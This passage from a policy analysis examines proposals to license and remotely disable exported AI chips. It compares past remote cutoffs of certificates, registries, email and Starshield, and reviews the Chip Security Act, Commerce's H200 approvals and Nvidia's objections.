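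The start-up has a stronger case if the refusal is about the start-up itself. When the issuer stops the chips because of the start-up's investor, the accusation is against the start-up, which should be able to answer it. The start-up could also join the provider's lawsuit. Three Xiaomi shareholders joined the company's suit, though the judge granted the injunction because of the harm to Xiaomi and didn't need to consider the harm to the shareholders. If neither route works, the start-up has only its rental contract, which may well excuse the provider when a government causes the interruption.

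A foreign state can join the dispute as an owner or on behalf of its companies. The export regulations count governments among the "persons" who can appeal, so a health ministry that owned its hospitals' chips could appeal to the Under Secretary. It would do badly in court. The appeals court in Washington held in a 2002 case against Libya that a foreign state isn't a "person" with due process rights, and no international court has general jurisdiction over US licensing decisions. A government that wanted to help a local cloud company would mostly have to rely on diplomacy, or on a right to complain that it had negotiated before allowing the chips to be installed.

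## Systems that already cut off access from a distance

Nobody has issued a licence for an AI chip yet, so no chip owner has lost one. But suppliers have been remotely cutting off websites, email accounts, tractors and satellite links for years, and some of those decisions came before a court or a parliament. These cutoffs give some evidence about who decides and on what grounds, how fast the service stops, what the customer can do about it, and how the service is restored.

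### Website certificates

A website certificate is a signed file that lets a visitor's browser confirm that the server it has reached belongs to the site's owner. Companies called certificate authorities sign these files, and browser makers keep lists of the authorities their browsers trust. An authority can revoke a certificate before it expires. A browser maker can also remove an authority from its list, and its browser then warns visitors away from every site that uses that authority's certificates.

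A browser maker is in much the same position as a chip maker with a firmware key, because it decides whose signatures its browser accepts, even though it doesn't sign the certificates itself.

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that issued both government-accredited and ordinary certificates. A hacker broke into its web servers on 17 June 2011 and had reached its secure network by 1 July, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch Govt*. The attack produced 531 false certificates, including one for Google, and may have compromised up to 300,000 users in Iran, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticised DigiNotar in *Operation Black Tulip* for not immediately telling its customers or the authorities.

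The *Operation Black Tulip Report* (2011) says DigiNotar revoked the false Google certificate on the evening of 29 August, the same evening it became public knowledge. But by 4 September more than 500 forgeries were known, and Google, Microsoft and Mozilla moved to distrust every certificate DigiNotar had ever issued, according to IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands*. The company went bankrupt. Its honest customers, including Dutch government services, had to get new certificates from another authority.

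This hurt those customers but was hard to avoid, since a browser can't distinguish a forged certificate from a genuine one when both carry a valid signature. A thief with a chip issuer's signing key would create the same problem. A website can switch to a rival authority the same day, but if chips accept only one issuer, ending trust in that issuer would stop every honest owner's chips until somebody replaced the key.

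### DigiCert's 24-hour deadline

In July 2024 DigiCert, a much larger authority, found a mistake in how it had checked that some customers controlled their domains. Customers prove control by adding a random value to the domain's public records, where DigiCert looks it up (DigiCert, 2024). For some customers, DigiCert had left out the underscore required at the start of the value. The rules of the CA/Browser Forum, an industry body of authorities and browser makers, gave DigiCert 24 hours to revoke the certificates, even if their holders had done nothing wrong.

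DigiCert notified customers at 22:36 UTC on 29 July that it would revoke 83,267 certificates within 24 hours. By the next morning, Alegeus Technologies, which runs employee-benefits websites for US companies, had asked a court in Utah for a temporary restraining order, which preserves the existing position until a fuller hearing. The judge granted it at 18:50 UTC, less than four hours before the deadline. These times come from *DigiCert*, the company's public incident report (Rowley, 2024). The order postponed the revocation of Alegeus's certificates for up to seven days, according to heise online's *DigiCert*.

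To get such an order, an applicant has to show that it would probably suffer irreparable harm and probably win the case, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order is in the public interest. Alegeus argued that people would lose access to their healthcare accounts, that waiting a week would not harm DigiCert, and that DigiCert had caused the problem. CA/B Forum's *Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides from an industry meeting in Tokyo, calls such orders "an existential threat". Their objections are that customers agree in advance to immediate revocation whenever the rules require it, and that the court didn't have all the contract documents.

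The objectors have a point, and it applies to chips too. A judge can easily see the harm to a named company whose website is about to fail, but has more trouble seeing the harm from a bad certificate, because it falls on strangers who may never know about it. A judge asked to keep a data centre running would have the same trouble seeing the harm a smuggler might do.

Within an hour of receiving the order, DigiCert gave everybody up to 120 hours. It was responding both to the lawsuit and to several large customers, who had warned of trouble with critical infrastructure. DigiCert had spent much of the day talking to them and to browser makers. Google's Chrome team replied that it had no authority to grant exceptions to a shared rule, that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks, and that a delay would require another public incident report. DigiCert had reason to take this seriously, because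 about a month earlier Chrome had announced that it would drop Entrust, another certificate authority, for a pattern of failures that included late revocations, as *Health Industry Company Sues to Prevent Certificate Revocation* (2024) recounts.

DigiCert first tried to judge each customer's case separately, asking anyone with "exceptional circumstances" to email an account number, an explanation and a completion date (DigiCert, 2024). By 1 August the requests had overwhelmed the team, so DigiCert extended the deadline to 3 August for every customer who had not already finished. Some customers had mistaken the original warning for phishing, and others said they never received it. DigiCert revoked the last of the website certificates on the evening of 3 August, about 118 hours after the notice. By then it had settled its dispute with Alegeus.

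A chip issuer that cut off a large group of owners at once would face the same flood of requests. DigiCert's experience suggests that a fixed grace period for everyone is better than exceptions that officials invent during the emergency, at least when the issuer is at fault. A typical 6.8-day chip licence could provide that period if the owner learned soon after loading it that it would not be renewed.

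One commenter on Rowley's report drew the opposite lesson, arguing that DigiCert would have avoided the whole affair if it had revoked the certificates first and told customers afterwards. The commenter is probably right about the issuer's incentives, which is a good reason to require notice by statute. A member of the Chrome team made a more constructive suggestion, to check each customer in several ways at the outset so that a flaw in one method wouldn't require revocation. An issuer could do the same with chip owners. If an owner had passed both a location test and an inspection, a bug later found in the location test wouldn't invalidate the inspection.

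### When a government asks the registry

Certificate authorities know what their own rules require, but RIPE NCC, a Dutch association that distributes and registers internet addresses, had to decide how to respond to an order whose legal force it didn't understand.

In 2011 the FBI was investigating DNSChanger, malware that put infected computers under the control of servers at certain addresses. The suspects had registered those addresses with RIPE NCC. The FBI asked the Dutch police to enforce a US court order, and on 8 November the police told RIPE NCC to lock the records of four address blocks until 22 March 2012, according to RIPE NCC's notice to members, *Update on police order of 8 November*. The lock stopped anyone from changing or transferring the registrations but did not disconnect anyone.

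RIPE NCC obeyed the police order before taking legal advice. In *NCC acting on registrations pursuant to "police order"?*, a member (Luck, 2011) reminded it that it had promised to act only on a valid Dutch court order. Its managing director, Axel Pawlik, replied that, according to counsel, refusing would make the association liable. Later independent advice contradicted this. The police had relied on a general article of the Police Act. RIPE NCC later argued that this article lets officers make people tolerate a limited intrusion but doesn't let them order anyone to act. RIPE NCC unlocked the records on 10 January 2012, nine weeks after the order.

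Unlocking the IP addresses also carried a risk. Dark Reading's *Some 'Operation Ghost Click' IP Addresses Back From The Dead* quoted a volunteer who warned that 200,000 to 300,000 computers were still infected and that a criminal who obtained the addresses could take control of those computers.

In March 2012 RIPE NCC also sued the Dutch state to clarify its legal position, because the prosecutor had reserved the right to seize its "administration" without explaining what that meant. The court dismissed the case as inadmissible in February 2013 (RIPE NCC, 2013). The judges saw no concrete and realistic threat of seizure, according to Internet Governance Project's *Court says RIPE NCC has no standing in Ghostclick case* (2013). Fifteen months after the order, no court had ruled on whether the order was lawful. Pawlik (2013), in *Handling Requests for Information, Orders and Investigations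 from Law Enforcement*, announced that RIPE NCC wouldn't appeal and would from then on carry out only legally binding orders.

A chip issuer, or a chip maker that distributes licences for an issuer, will receive letters from police forces, ministries and foreign courts, and its staff may have only a day to decide which to obey. Publishing a list beforehand of who can give it a binding order, and in what form, would help the staff as much as the owners.

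On 28 February 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's domain names, to cut off Russian access. It wanted ICANN to revoke Russia's national domains, such as .ru, arrange for the certificates of sites within them to be revoked, and shut down some of the root servers in Russia (machines near the top of the domain-name system). ICANN's chief executive refused two days later (Marby, 2022). He wrote that ICANN has "no sanction-levying authority", according to Digital Watch's *ICANN responds to Ukraine’s request to cut Russia off*. He also said that no single actor can shut down a decentralised internet, as The Independent's *Russia to remain on internet as authorities refuse Ukraine’s demand* reported.

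Few applicants could be more sympathetic, so this is decent evidence that a technical body can stay neutral under pressure. But ICANN could say that punishing people was outside its role, which a chip issuer can't say because its purpose is to refuse people. The closest equivalent would be a short, closed list of grounds for refusal in the issuer's founding law. If a government asked an official to cut off an enemy's hospitals, the official could then truthfully answer that being at war isn't a ground for refusal.

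### When the vendor holds the switch

Most suppliers have no founding law or industry rulebook, only contracts and whatever their home government tells them.

The best-known remote shutdown of machinery involved farm vehicles stolen in Ukraine. In spring 2022 Russian troops took 27 of them, worth nearly $5 million, from Agrotek, a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol, and shipped some 700 miles to Chechnya. CTV News, carrying a CNN report, says that the thieves found the equipment locked on arrival. GPS had tracked it to the village of Zakhan Yurt. The story comes from one unnamed Ukrainian businessman, and retellings differ on who locked the machines. Farm Equipment (2022) says the dealer did, LADbible's *John Deere remotely deactivates tractors stolen by Russian army* (2022) says the manufacturer did, and The Drive's *John Deere Tractors Stolen by Russia in Ukraine Remotely Disabled*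 (2022) notes that the reports don't say.

People who favor an off-switch for chips tend to like this story, which shows that disabling stolen equipment can deprive a thief of its use. But the victim presumably wanted the machines stopped, and nobody needed to give the Russian army a way to appeal. In a licensing dispute, the person holding the chips usually bought them and says they are legally theirs.

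#### Nayara Energy

Nayara Energy is an Indian oil company with about 8% of the country's refining capacity, and Russia's Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, and within ten days Microsoft had suspended services the company had paid for, including email. Nayara called this a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, S&P Global reported, and petitioned the Delhi High Court.

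The court issued notice of the case to Microsoft on Monday 28 July. Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025), and the court closed the case, leaving Nayara free to return to court if the problem recurred. Nayara reported no data loss, according to Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025). Lokmat Times' *Microsoft restores services to Russian oil firm Nayara Energy after court case* (2025) reports that Microsoft said it was talking to the EU about continuing the service.

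Nayara was also cutting production at the time, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the cuts to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, so it would be wrong to blame the loss of email. The timing suggests that the lawsuit led Microsoft to restore the services, though the talks with the EU may have helped. No judge ruled on whether Microsoft had interpreted the sanctions correctly. The sanctions stayed in place after Microsoft restored the services, which suggests that the company had some choice all along.

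#### The prosecutor's email

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). In May, the Associated Press article *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, 2025) cited ICC staff as saying that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address, and reported that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied in June that the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Smith's statement doesn't strictly contradict the Associated Press report, because the court could keep its services even if Khan lost his account.

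Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs in February 2026 that ending Khan's access had been the ICC's decision, "not Microsoft's" (House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record. The company still maintains that the court controls which of its own staff have access, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, which summarises a report in The Register.

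Both sides may be partly right. If a supplier tells a customer that it can no longer serve one employee, and the customer then closes the account, each can say the other decided. An issuer that quietly pressed a cloud company to drop a tenant would create the same confusion, and the tenant wouldn't know whom to sue. A written order naming the issuer would prevent this.

In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that "we decide what products and services to offer" and that Microsoft had disabled some services to one unit of Israel's defence ministry after reviewing allegations in a newspaper. That cut-off was fairly narrow.

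### Starshield

The most recent case concerns Starshield, the military version of SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet. The US government buys the service from SpaceX, and Ukraine has had access to it since 2024. Nobody has publicly taken responsibility for the case.

One night in October 2026, Ukrainian drones began losing their Starshield connection when they flew faster than 160 km/h. Russian attack drones can fly at up to 320 km/h, so interceptors that relied on the connection had little chance of catching them. *Systém Starshield na Ukrajině opět plně funguje, píší média*, from the Czech public broadcaster ČT24, says that the army had no warning, and that sources in Ukraine's defence ministry said service was normal again by that Thursday. President Zelenskyy said afterwards that the speed had not fully returned.

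KJZZ's *Ukraine and the U.S. are at odds over Starshield* (2026) reported that he claimed SpaceX had acted on a message from the American government. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that any limits "are decided by the US military and ultimately POTUS" (the president). Trump said he wasn't responsible and didn't think Musk was. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that nobody at the White House had ordered a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Ukraine's Starshield contract with US expires next year, diplomat says* reported that on 5 November a senior Ukrainian diplomat said Kyiv had asked the Pentagon, the White House and SpaceX, and "nobody provided answers".

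A second dispute followed a week later. Ukrainian officials said that new restrictions had caused 10% of missions to fail on the first day, 50% on the second and all of them on the third. According to UNN's *SpaceX denied changes following reports of a new Starshield outage for Ukraine* (2026), SpaceX told Axios, "That is not true. No changes have occurred."

On 20 November Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, wrote to Musk to ask who had made the October decision and whether SpaceX had acted on its own. His staff had already asked several times without a useful answer. He threatened to withhold support for funding SpaceX's government systems, according to Focus' *Мільярдні контракти SpaceX під загрозою* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. A bipartisan group of senators had also asked the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate. This pressure is serious,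 but Ukraine has to rely on American politicians to apply it.

The suspicion of SpaceX has some history. Mint's *Elon Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Sept 2022*, which carries a Reuters investigation, cites three people who said Musk had ordered engineers to cut coverage around Kherson during a Ukrainian advance. SpaceX called the report inaccurate without saying what was wrong with it.

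Ukraine could at least time its drones. An owner whose chips slowed down would have similar trouble proving that somebody had throttled them, because heat, a software fault or a bad cable can also slow a chip. A full halt is easier to prove, but the owner still might not know who caused it. Petrie and colleagues want authorities to be able to prove which licences they have and haven't issued, which would help considerably. If the issuer had to publish a signed record of every refusal, with the name of whoever requested the refusal, three parties couldn't spend weeks blaming one another.

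### The cases side by side

| Case | Who decided | Ground | How fast | Recourse | How service returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Browser makers | Over 500 forged certificates | Within a week of the news | None reported | Customers went to other authorities |
| DigiCert, 2024 | DigiCert, under an industry rule | Its own faulty check | 24 hours planned, five days in practice | Court order within a day | Customers installed new certificates |
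| RIPE NCC, 2011 | Dutch police, at the FBI's request | A criminal investigation | Registry obeyed promptly | Lawsuit, dismissed after about 11 months | Registry lifted the lock after nine weeks |
| ICANN, 2022 | ICANN, which refused to act | No authority to punish | Two days | Not needed by Russia | Service never stopped |
| John Deere, 2022 | Dealer or maker, accounts differ | Theft | By arrival in Chechnya | None reported | No reported return |
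| Nayara, 2025 | Microsoft | EU sanctions | Within ten days of the sanctions | Petition to an Indian court | Microsoft restored it two days after the court's notice |
| Khan, 2025 | Disputed between Microsoft and the ICC | US sanctions | Within 14 weeks of the sanctions | None reported | He moved to a Swiss provider |
| Starshield, October 2026 | Disputed between SpaceX and the US government | None given | Overnight | Diplomacy and Congress | Within days, though Zelenskyy says only partly |

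This table can't be used to estimate a failure rate. These cases became known because somebody important lost service or somebody complained loudly, while a vendor's routine suspensions for fraud or unpaid bills don't make the news. Suppose, using invented figures, that a vendor makes 10,000 justified cut-offs a year and 10 mistaken ones, and that newspapers report half of the mistakes but only one in 1,000 of the rest. Readers would hear about five mistakes and ten justified cut-offs and might conclude that a third were wrong, when the true figure is 0.1%. The table can also understate the rate, because a small firm that loses its email and can't afford a lawyer never appears in it.

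The cases support a more modest conclusion, that written rules made it much easier to find out what had happened. Within hours, Alegeus knew which company had made the decision, which rule it had applied and what the deadline was, and could take that information to a judge. Ukraine had far more influence than Alegeus but still didn't have this information weeks later. The rule wasn't especially good, since many customers couldn't meet its 24-hour deadline, but people could dispute it.

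Going to court worked quickly for Alegeus and Nayara, though no judge made a final decision on who was right in either case. Each had sued a private company that did business in the court's territory and had cut off, or was about to cut off, a contracted service. RIPE NCC asked for a ruling about future orders and did not get one. A chip owner whose licence was about to run out would have an urgent case, unlike RIPE NCC, but might have trouble finding a defendant who could help.

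A cloud company in Malaysia might get its licences from a US regulator, with the chip maker only passing them on. A Malaysian judge might be able to order the maker's local office to deliver any licence it holds. But if the regulator never signed one, the office would have nothing to deliver, and the regulator and its signing key are in Washington. Microsoft, by contrast, could obey an Indian court because it could restore the service itself. The Utah order only told DigiCert to leave things as they were, and a similar order wouldn't keep a metered chip running.

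### What a customer can switch to

The disputes over Khan's email and Starshield both raised the question of how much control Washington has over American suppliers. Charlie Maynard, a British MP, told Milward that Washington has much more leverage over Microsoft than anybody else does. China questioned Nvidia about possible remote controls in its chips out of the same fear of American control. The ICC didn't wait to find out how much leverage Washington had. By the end of October 2025 it had decided to replace Microsoft's office software with Open Desk, according to the University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025).

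Few owners of AI chips could find a replacement that quickly. A website can get a new certificate within days and a prosecutor can open a new email account in minutes, but the owner of a stopped cluster has to buy other chips, wait for delivery and install them. If the new chips also need licences, the owner has to apply to the issuer that has just refused it. Ukraine's position is the closest to this. It had no ready substitute for Starshield, and its contract runs out in mid-2027, so it had to ask for a renewal while it was asking for explanations.

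Milward offered the MPs two protections for customers worried about this. Microsoft would defend its government customers in US courts, he said, and it sells a service called Azure Local that can run some kinds of work for a time without a connection to Microsoft. Reserve licences would do roughly the same for a chip as Azure Local. They couldn't settle a dispute, but they would keep a hospital's systems running for longer than the two days Nayara had to wait after the court's notice, and perhaps for the five days DigiCert's customers needed. To last through RIPE NCC's lawsuit, which took roughly 11 months, an owner would have needed about 50 stored licences of 6.8 days each, and no issuer that wanted a working off-switch would agree to that.

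## What lawmakers, Nvidia and buyer countries have done so far

In May 2025 US Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, wanted Congress to order two sets of rules for AI chips. The first would require tracking exported chips to check that they were where their export licences allowed. The second would require a way to stop chips from starting up if they weren't properly licensed. Foster expected the startup block to be harder to build than the tracking, but said it was time to start discussing both (Reuters, *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*, 2025).

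Ten days later Foster and seven other House members introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chip makers to include location technology before exporting their chips (Reuters, 2025). The bill left out the start-up check, and Foster has yet to introduce one that would let anyone stop a chip from running. In March 2026 a House committee approved a revised version 42 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*. Members of both parties were evidently willing to let the government find out where a chip is.

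Tracking chips is useful even without a way to switch them off. Tim Fist, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that BIS had no idea which exported chips to investigate first. Location checks would separate the chips that very probably hadn't been smuggled from those that deserved a closer look. If a check wrongly flags a chip, the owner gets a visit from an inspector, which does much less damage than shutting down a data centre.

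### What the Chip Security Act would require

Lawmakers have rewritten the bill several times. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a version from late June, would add it to the annual defence bill. Negotiators may have changed the wording since.

The amendment gives the decisions to the Secretary of Commerce, who would consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Commerce would have 210 days to report on the available methods, 270 days to propose rules and a year to bring them into force. From then on, every AI data-centre chip sent abroad would need a "chip security mechanism", meaning a reliable way to check whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a country under a US arms embargo or to any other country Commerce names.

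A mechanism could be a regular site inspection, a statement from a trusted company that it can account for all its chips, a ping from a landmark server, or anything else that Commerce finds convincing. Commerce may set different requirements for each region and even for each party. A Malaysian cloud company might have to answer pings, while an American company with a data centre nearby might only have to file a statement.

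Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that this record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. The record would also give Commerce much of what a licence issuer needs, since an issuer that signs licences from a list of approved owners must first know which chips exist and who has them.

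The Secretary may waive any of the requirements, but only after finding that they unduly burden US competitiveness, that they conflict with national security, and that existing export powers haven't dealt with competition from foreign chips that lack such a mechanism. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. The amendment does not require a similar explanation of why one owner faces stricter checks than another.

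The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) and a July redraft, the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), show that the bill has softened since its introduction.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House redraft, July 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to impose the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the chip needs | Location verification | Location verification, which can include audits and company statements | Any reliable check for diversion, including audits and company statements |
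| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Disabling chips | Commerce studies ways to alter illicitly acquired chips | No instruction to require a kill switch | No instruction to require a kill switch |
| Hearing or appeal for the owner | None | None | None |

Some of the softening happened quite late. In the committee's March 2026 text, which Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted. By June, the wording had changed to "may include." If Commerce left the duty out, the government might not learn that a chip had failed its check.

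### Whether Commerce could switch a chip off

The June amendment says that nothing in it "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require a mechanism that might hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing (stopping a chip from working outside a set area). This wording leaves open whether Commerce could choose to require such a mechanism, so it isn't a ban.

Commerce might find the power to require an off-switch elsewhere in the amendment. A later study must consider any method the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use of chips, and Commerce may then require "enhanced" mechanisms. A government lawyer could argue that these include an off-switch. A chip maker's lawyer would reply that the enhancements are meant to improve the checks for diversion, and that Congress would be unlikely to grant such a drastic power in the same text that disclaims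 it. The chip maker probably has the better argument, but it would still need a court willing to hear the case.

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes the bill as much more protective than its text. It says the draft prohibits any feature that could "disable functionality without due process". None of the three versions in the table contains the words "due process" or prohibits off-switches, so a chip owner who trusted the summary would expect a hearing that the bill doesn't provide. The May 2025 Senate bill came closer to the opposite by directing Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. CSIS also gives the deadline as 180 days, which matches the May bill, but its description of the kill-switch language better fits the July redraft. It may have combined two drafts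 or relied on a third.

The June amendment gives an owner under suspicion no right to see the evidence, answer it or appeal. The closest it comes to protecting an individual owner is a line about giving people "reasonable time" to verify or repair a mechanism before they have to report that it has failed. It also requires public consultation on the rules.

The amendment also makes the new rules harder to challenge in court because it applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act to them. That section contains the exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act that left Changji Esquel with only its "Hail Mary" argument. For tracking, at least, Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who offered the amendment, has therefore chosen the less generous of the two legal frameworks for chip rules. The rules would also apply only to chips outside the United States, whose owners often have the weakest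 claims in American courts.

### The defence bill and Foster's next attempt

The Chip Security Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put it in the final defence bill, Maggie Eastland reported for Bloomberg. He also cleared the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. By 4 December congressional leaders had not published the defence bill's final text, and Congress had not passed the bill.

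The three chip measures have a good chance of becoming law through the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes a Brookings Institution researcher who thinks President Trump would have to sign the bill because he wants the military spending. In the same report, the head of an advocacy group gives at least a couple of the measures up to a 65% chance of passing. But in 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, got a similar measure removed from that year's defence bill, so these three could also be removed before the vote.

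*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) traces the bills' recent momentum to the scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset.

Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require licences to operate advanced chips, according to Infobae. Each chip would check its licence before going online. This was his second aim in May 2025. His party will control the House from January, which should help him get a hearing.

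There is no bill text yet, so it's too early to know who would sign the licences or what would happen to an owner who couldn't get one. How long a chip can run before it needs a new licence will matter a great deal. If a chip checks its licence only at startup, an owner who has lost authorization can keep it running for months by never restarting it. In Petrie's design, the meter runs out in about a week. Checking only at startup gives an owner time to appeal but is a poor way to stop a smuggler, so Foster will probably hear from supporters of both designs.

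He will also need much more detail than the Chip Security Act has. Congress can leave the standard of proof vague in a tracking law because a false alarm leads only to more questions, but the same vagueness in a licensing law would let an official shut down a data centre because of one unusual location reading.

### The US government as a licensor

The US Commerce Department, which would likely issue any American chip licence, has already made decisions about who may buy chips. Its most revealing decisions concern Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips.

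On 4 December 2025 a bipartisan group of senators proposed halting export licences for advanced chips to China, Russia and other adversaries for at least 30 months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Block Nvidia From Selling Top AI Chips to China* (2025). But that same month the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied the administration for months.

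The revenue share gives the licensor a financial interest in saying yes. Suppose an H200 sells for $30,000 (an assumed price). Each approved sale then brings the government $7,500. Licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November show that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, as Lau and colleagues report. If the same price and terms applied to all of them, the government's share would be

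$$880{,}000\times\$30{,}000\times0.25=\$6.6\ \text{billion}$$

None of those chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China, so the government may have collected little or nothing from them. The incentive still weakens the case for having Commerce issue chip licences. A regulator's main advantage over a chip maker as issuer was that it had no sales to protect, and it loses part of that advantage when its government takes a quarter of the revenue.

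The records also show that two departments of the same government can treat a company differently. Commerce had approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. An owner approved by one department could be blacklisted by another a few months later. If its chip licence had to be renewed every week, it might then lose the use of chips it had already paid for.

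#### What the record proves

The approvals are documented, but Commerce's reasons for them are much less certain. The *New York Times* reported that the approved buyers and server assemblers included firms tied to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. Such ties may be good grounds for refusal, but they don't prove that the chips would have gone to the military. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions, but have not published a finding.

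The *Times* also reported that Commerce agents had been investigating Megaspeed for months when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department followed proper procedure. The sequence doesn't show that the lawyers caused the transfer, though the timing looks bad. The transfer could even have been an escalation, since prosecutors bring criminal cases. On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which is not a conviction.

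Nobody has shown that money or lobbying decided a particular licence, but a refused applicant would have good reason to suspect it and couldn't easily find out. Applicants would have less reason for suspicion if the issuer published a list of grounds for its decisions and took no share of the revenue.

### How much room to leave for bargaining

Congress's main response to the H200 decision is the AI Overwatch Act. Commerce can currently allow or block advanced chip exports without asking Congress. The act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to export rules, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard. It would also bar sales to China of chips at or above Blackwell's level. Eastland says the ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe the updated version as permanent.

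This kind of review would mainly make it harder for a future president to loosen the rules for China, as its sponsors intend. It would do very little for a company that Commerce has wrongly refused, because Congress would review changes to the rules, not the company's application.

There is a reasonable case for leaving officials some discretion. A government can ask for something in return for chips, but it loses that leverage if a statute decides in advance who can buy them. Rules also go out of date. Once China can make chips equivalent to the banned ones, a ban does less good and may only cost American companies sales. Export controls also depend on allies, who expect to negotiate. The Match Act gives US officials a period to negotiate with key allies before imposing controls on foreign companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines.

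When licences are used for bargaining, a refusal may have nothing to do with the owner's conduct. If an issuer withholds licences because a trade negotiation is going badly, the owner can't get them back by proving where its chips are or who rents them. To keep the threat credible, the issuer would sometimes have to carry it out, cutting off owners who had done nothing wrong. This would also help smugglers, because they could claim that their refusals were political and other governments might believe them.

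Much of this conflict goes away if negotiators can bargain only over future sales. Washington could then offer China or Malaysia more or fewer new chips, while owners of existing chips kept their licences unless they had broken a published rule. Officials would lose some leverage, because a threat to shut off chips already in use is far more frightening than a threat to delay an order, but that is also why owners need protection. Congress would have to write the limit into the licensing law, because an administration in a hard negotiation is unlikely to observe it voluntarily.

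### Nvidia's objections and the replies to them

In 2025, Nvidia responded publicly to the idea of remote control with "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." This may well be accurate about the chips it sells, but it is less reassuring as a promise about the future, because Nvidia holds the firmware key and could add a licence check in its next update.

The industry has also objected to tracking, a much milder measure. In May 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's AI chips to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

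Foster says that Nvidia's representatives were more encouraging in private. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, quotes him recalling their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account, but the case that tracking is feasible doesn't depend on it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, notes that Nvidia has already called software-based location checks "technically feasible to develop". At the end of November, Nvidia also told some foreign cloud providers that they would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which is hard to reconcile with the view that tracking can't be done.

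The association's complaint is stronger where it calls the technology untested. Trade groups want someone to validate it "at a global deployment scale" before the law takes effect. The Action Fund calls this a Catch-22, because nobody can test a system worldwide before deploying it. Both have a point, and a sensible compromise would be to track a large number of chips for a year without penalizing failed checks, then publish how many lawful chips failed. Nvidia now has a large enough fleet for that trial.

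CSIS collects several other objections, of varying strength:

- Smugglers could use proxies or artificial delays to mislead a location check. Added delay can hide where a chip is, but it can't produce a fast reply.
- Big cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once, so silence isn't proof of diversion. This is right, and it is a good reason not to treat a missed ping as grounds for refusing a licence.
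- A redesigned chip takes two or three years to reach the market. That counted for more against the original 180-day deadline than it does now, because the June amendment allows a year and doesn't direct Commerce to require physical changes to the hardware.
- A location check can't tell whether a chip in Singapore is serving an American university or a Chinese military contractor, which is true.

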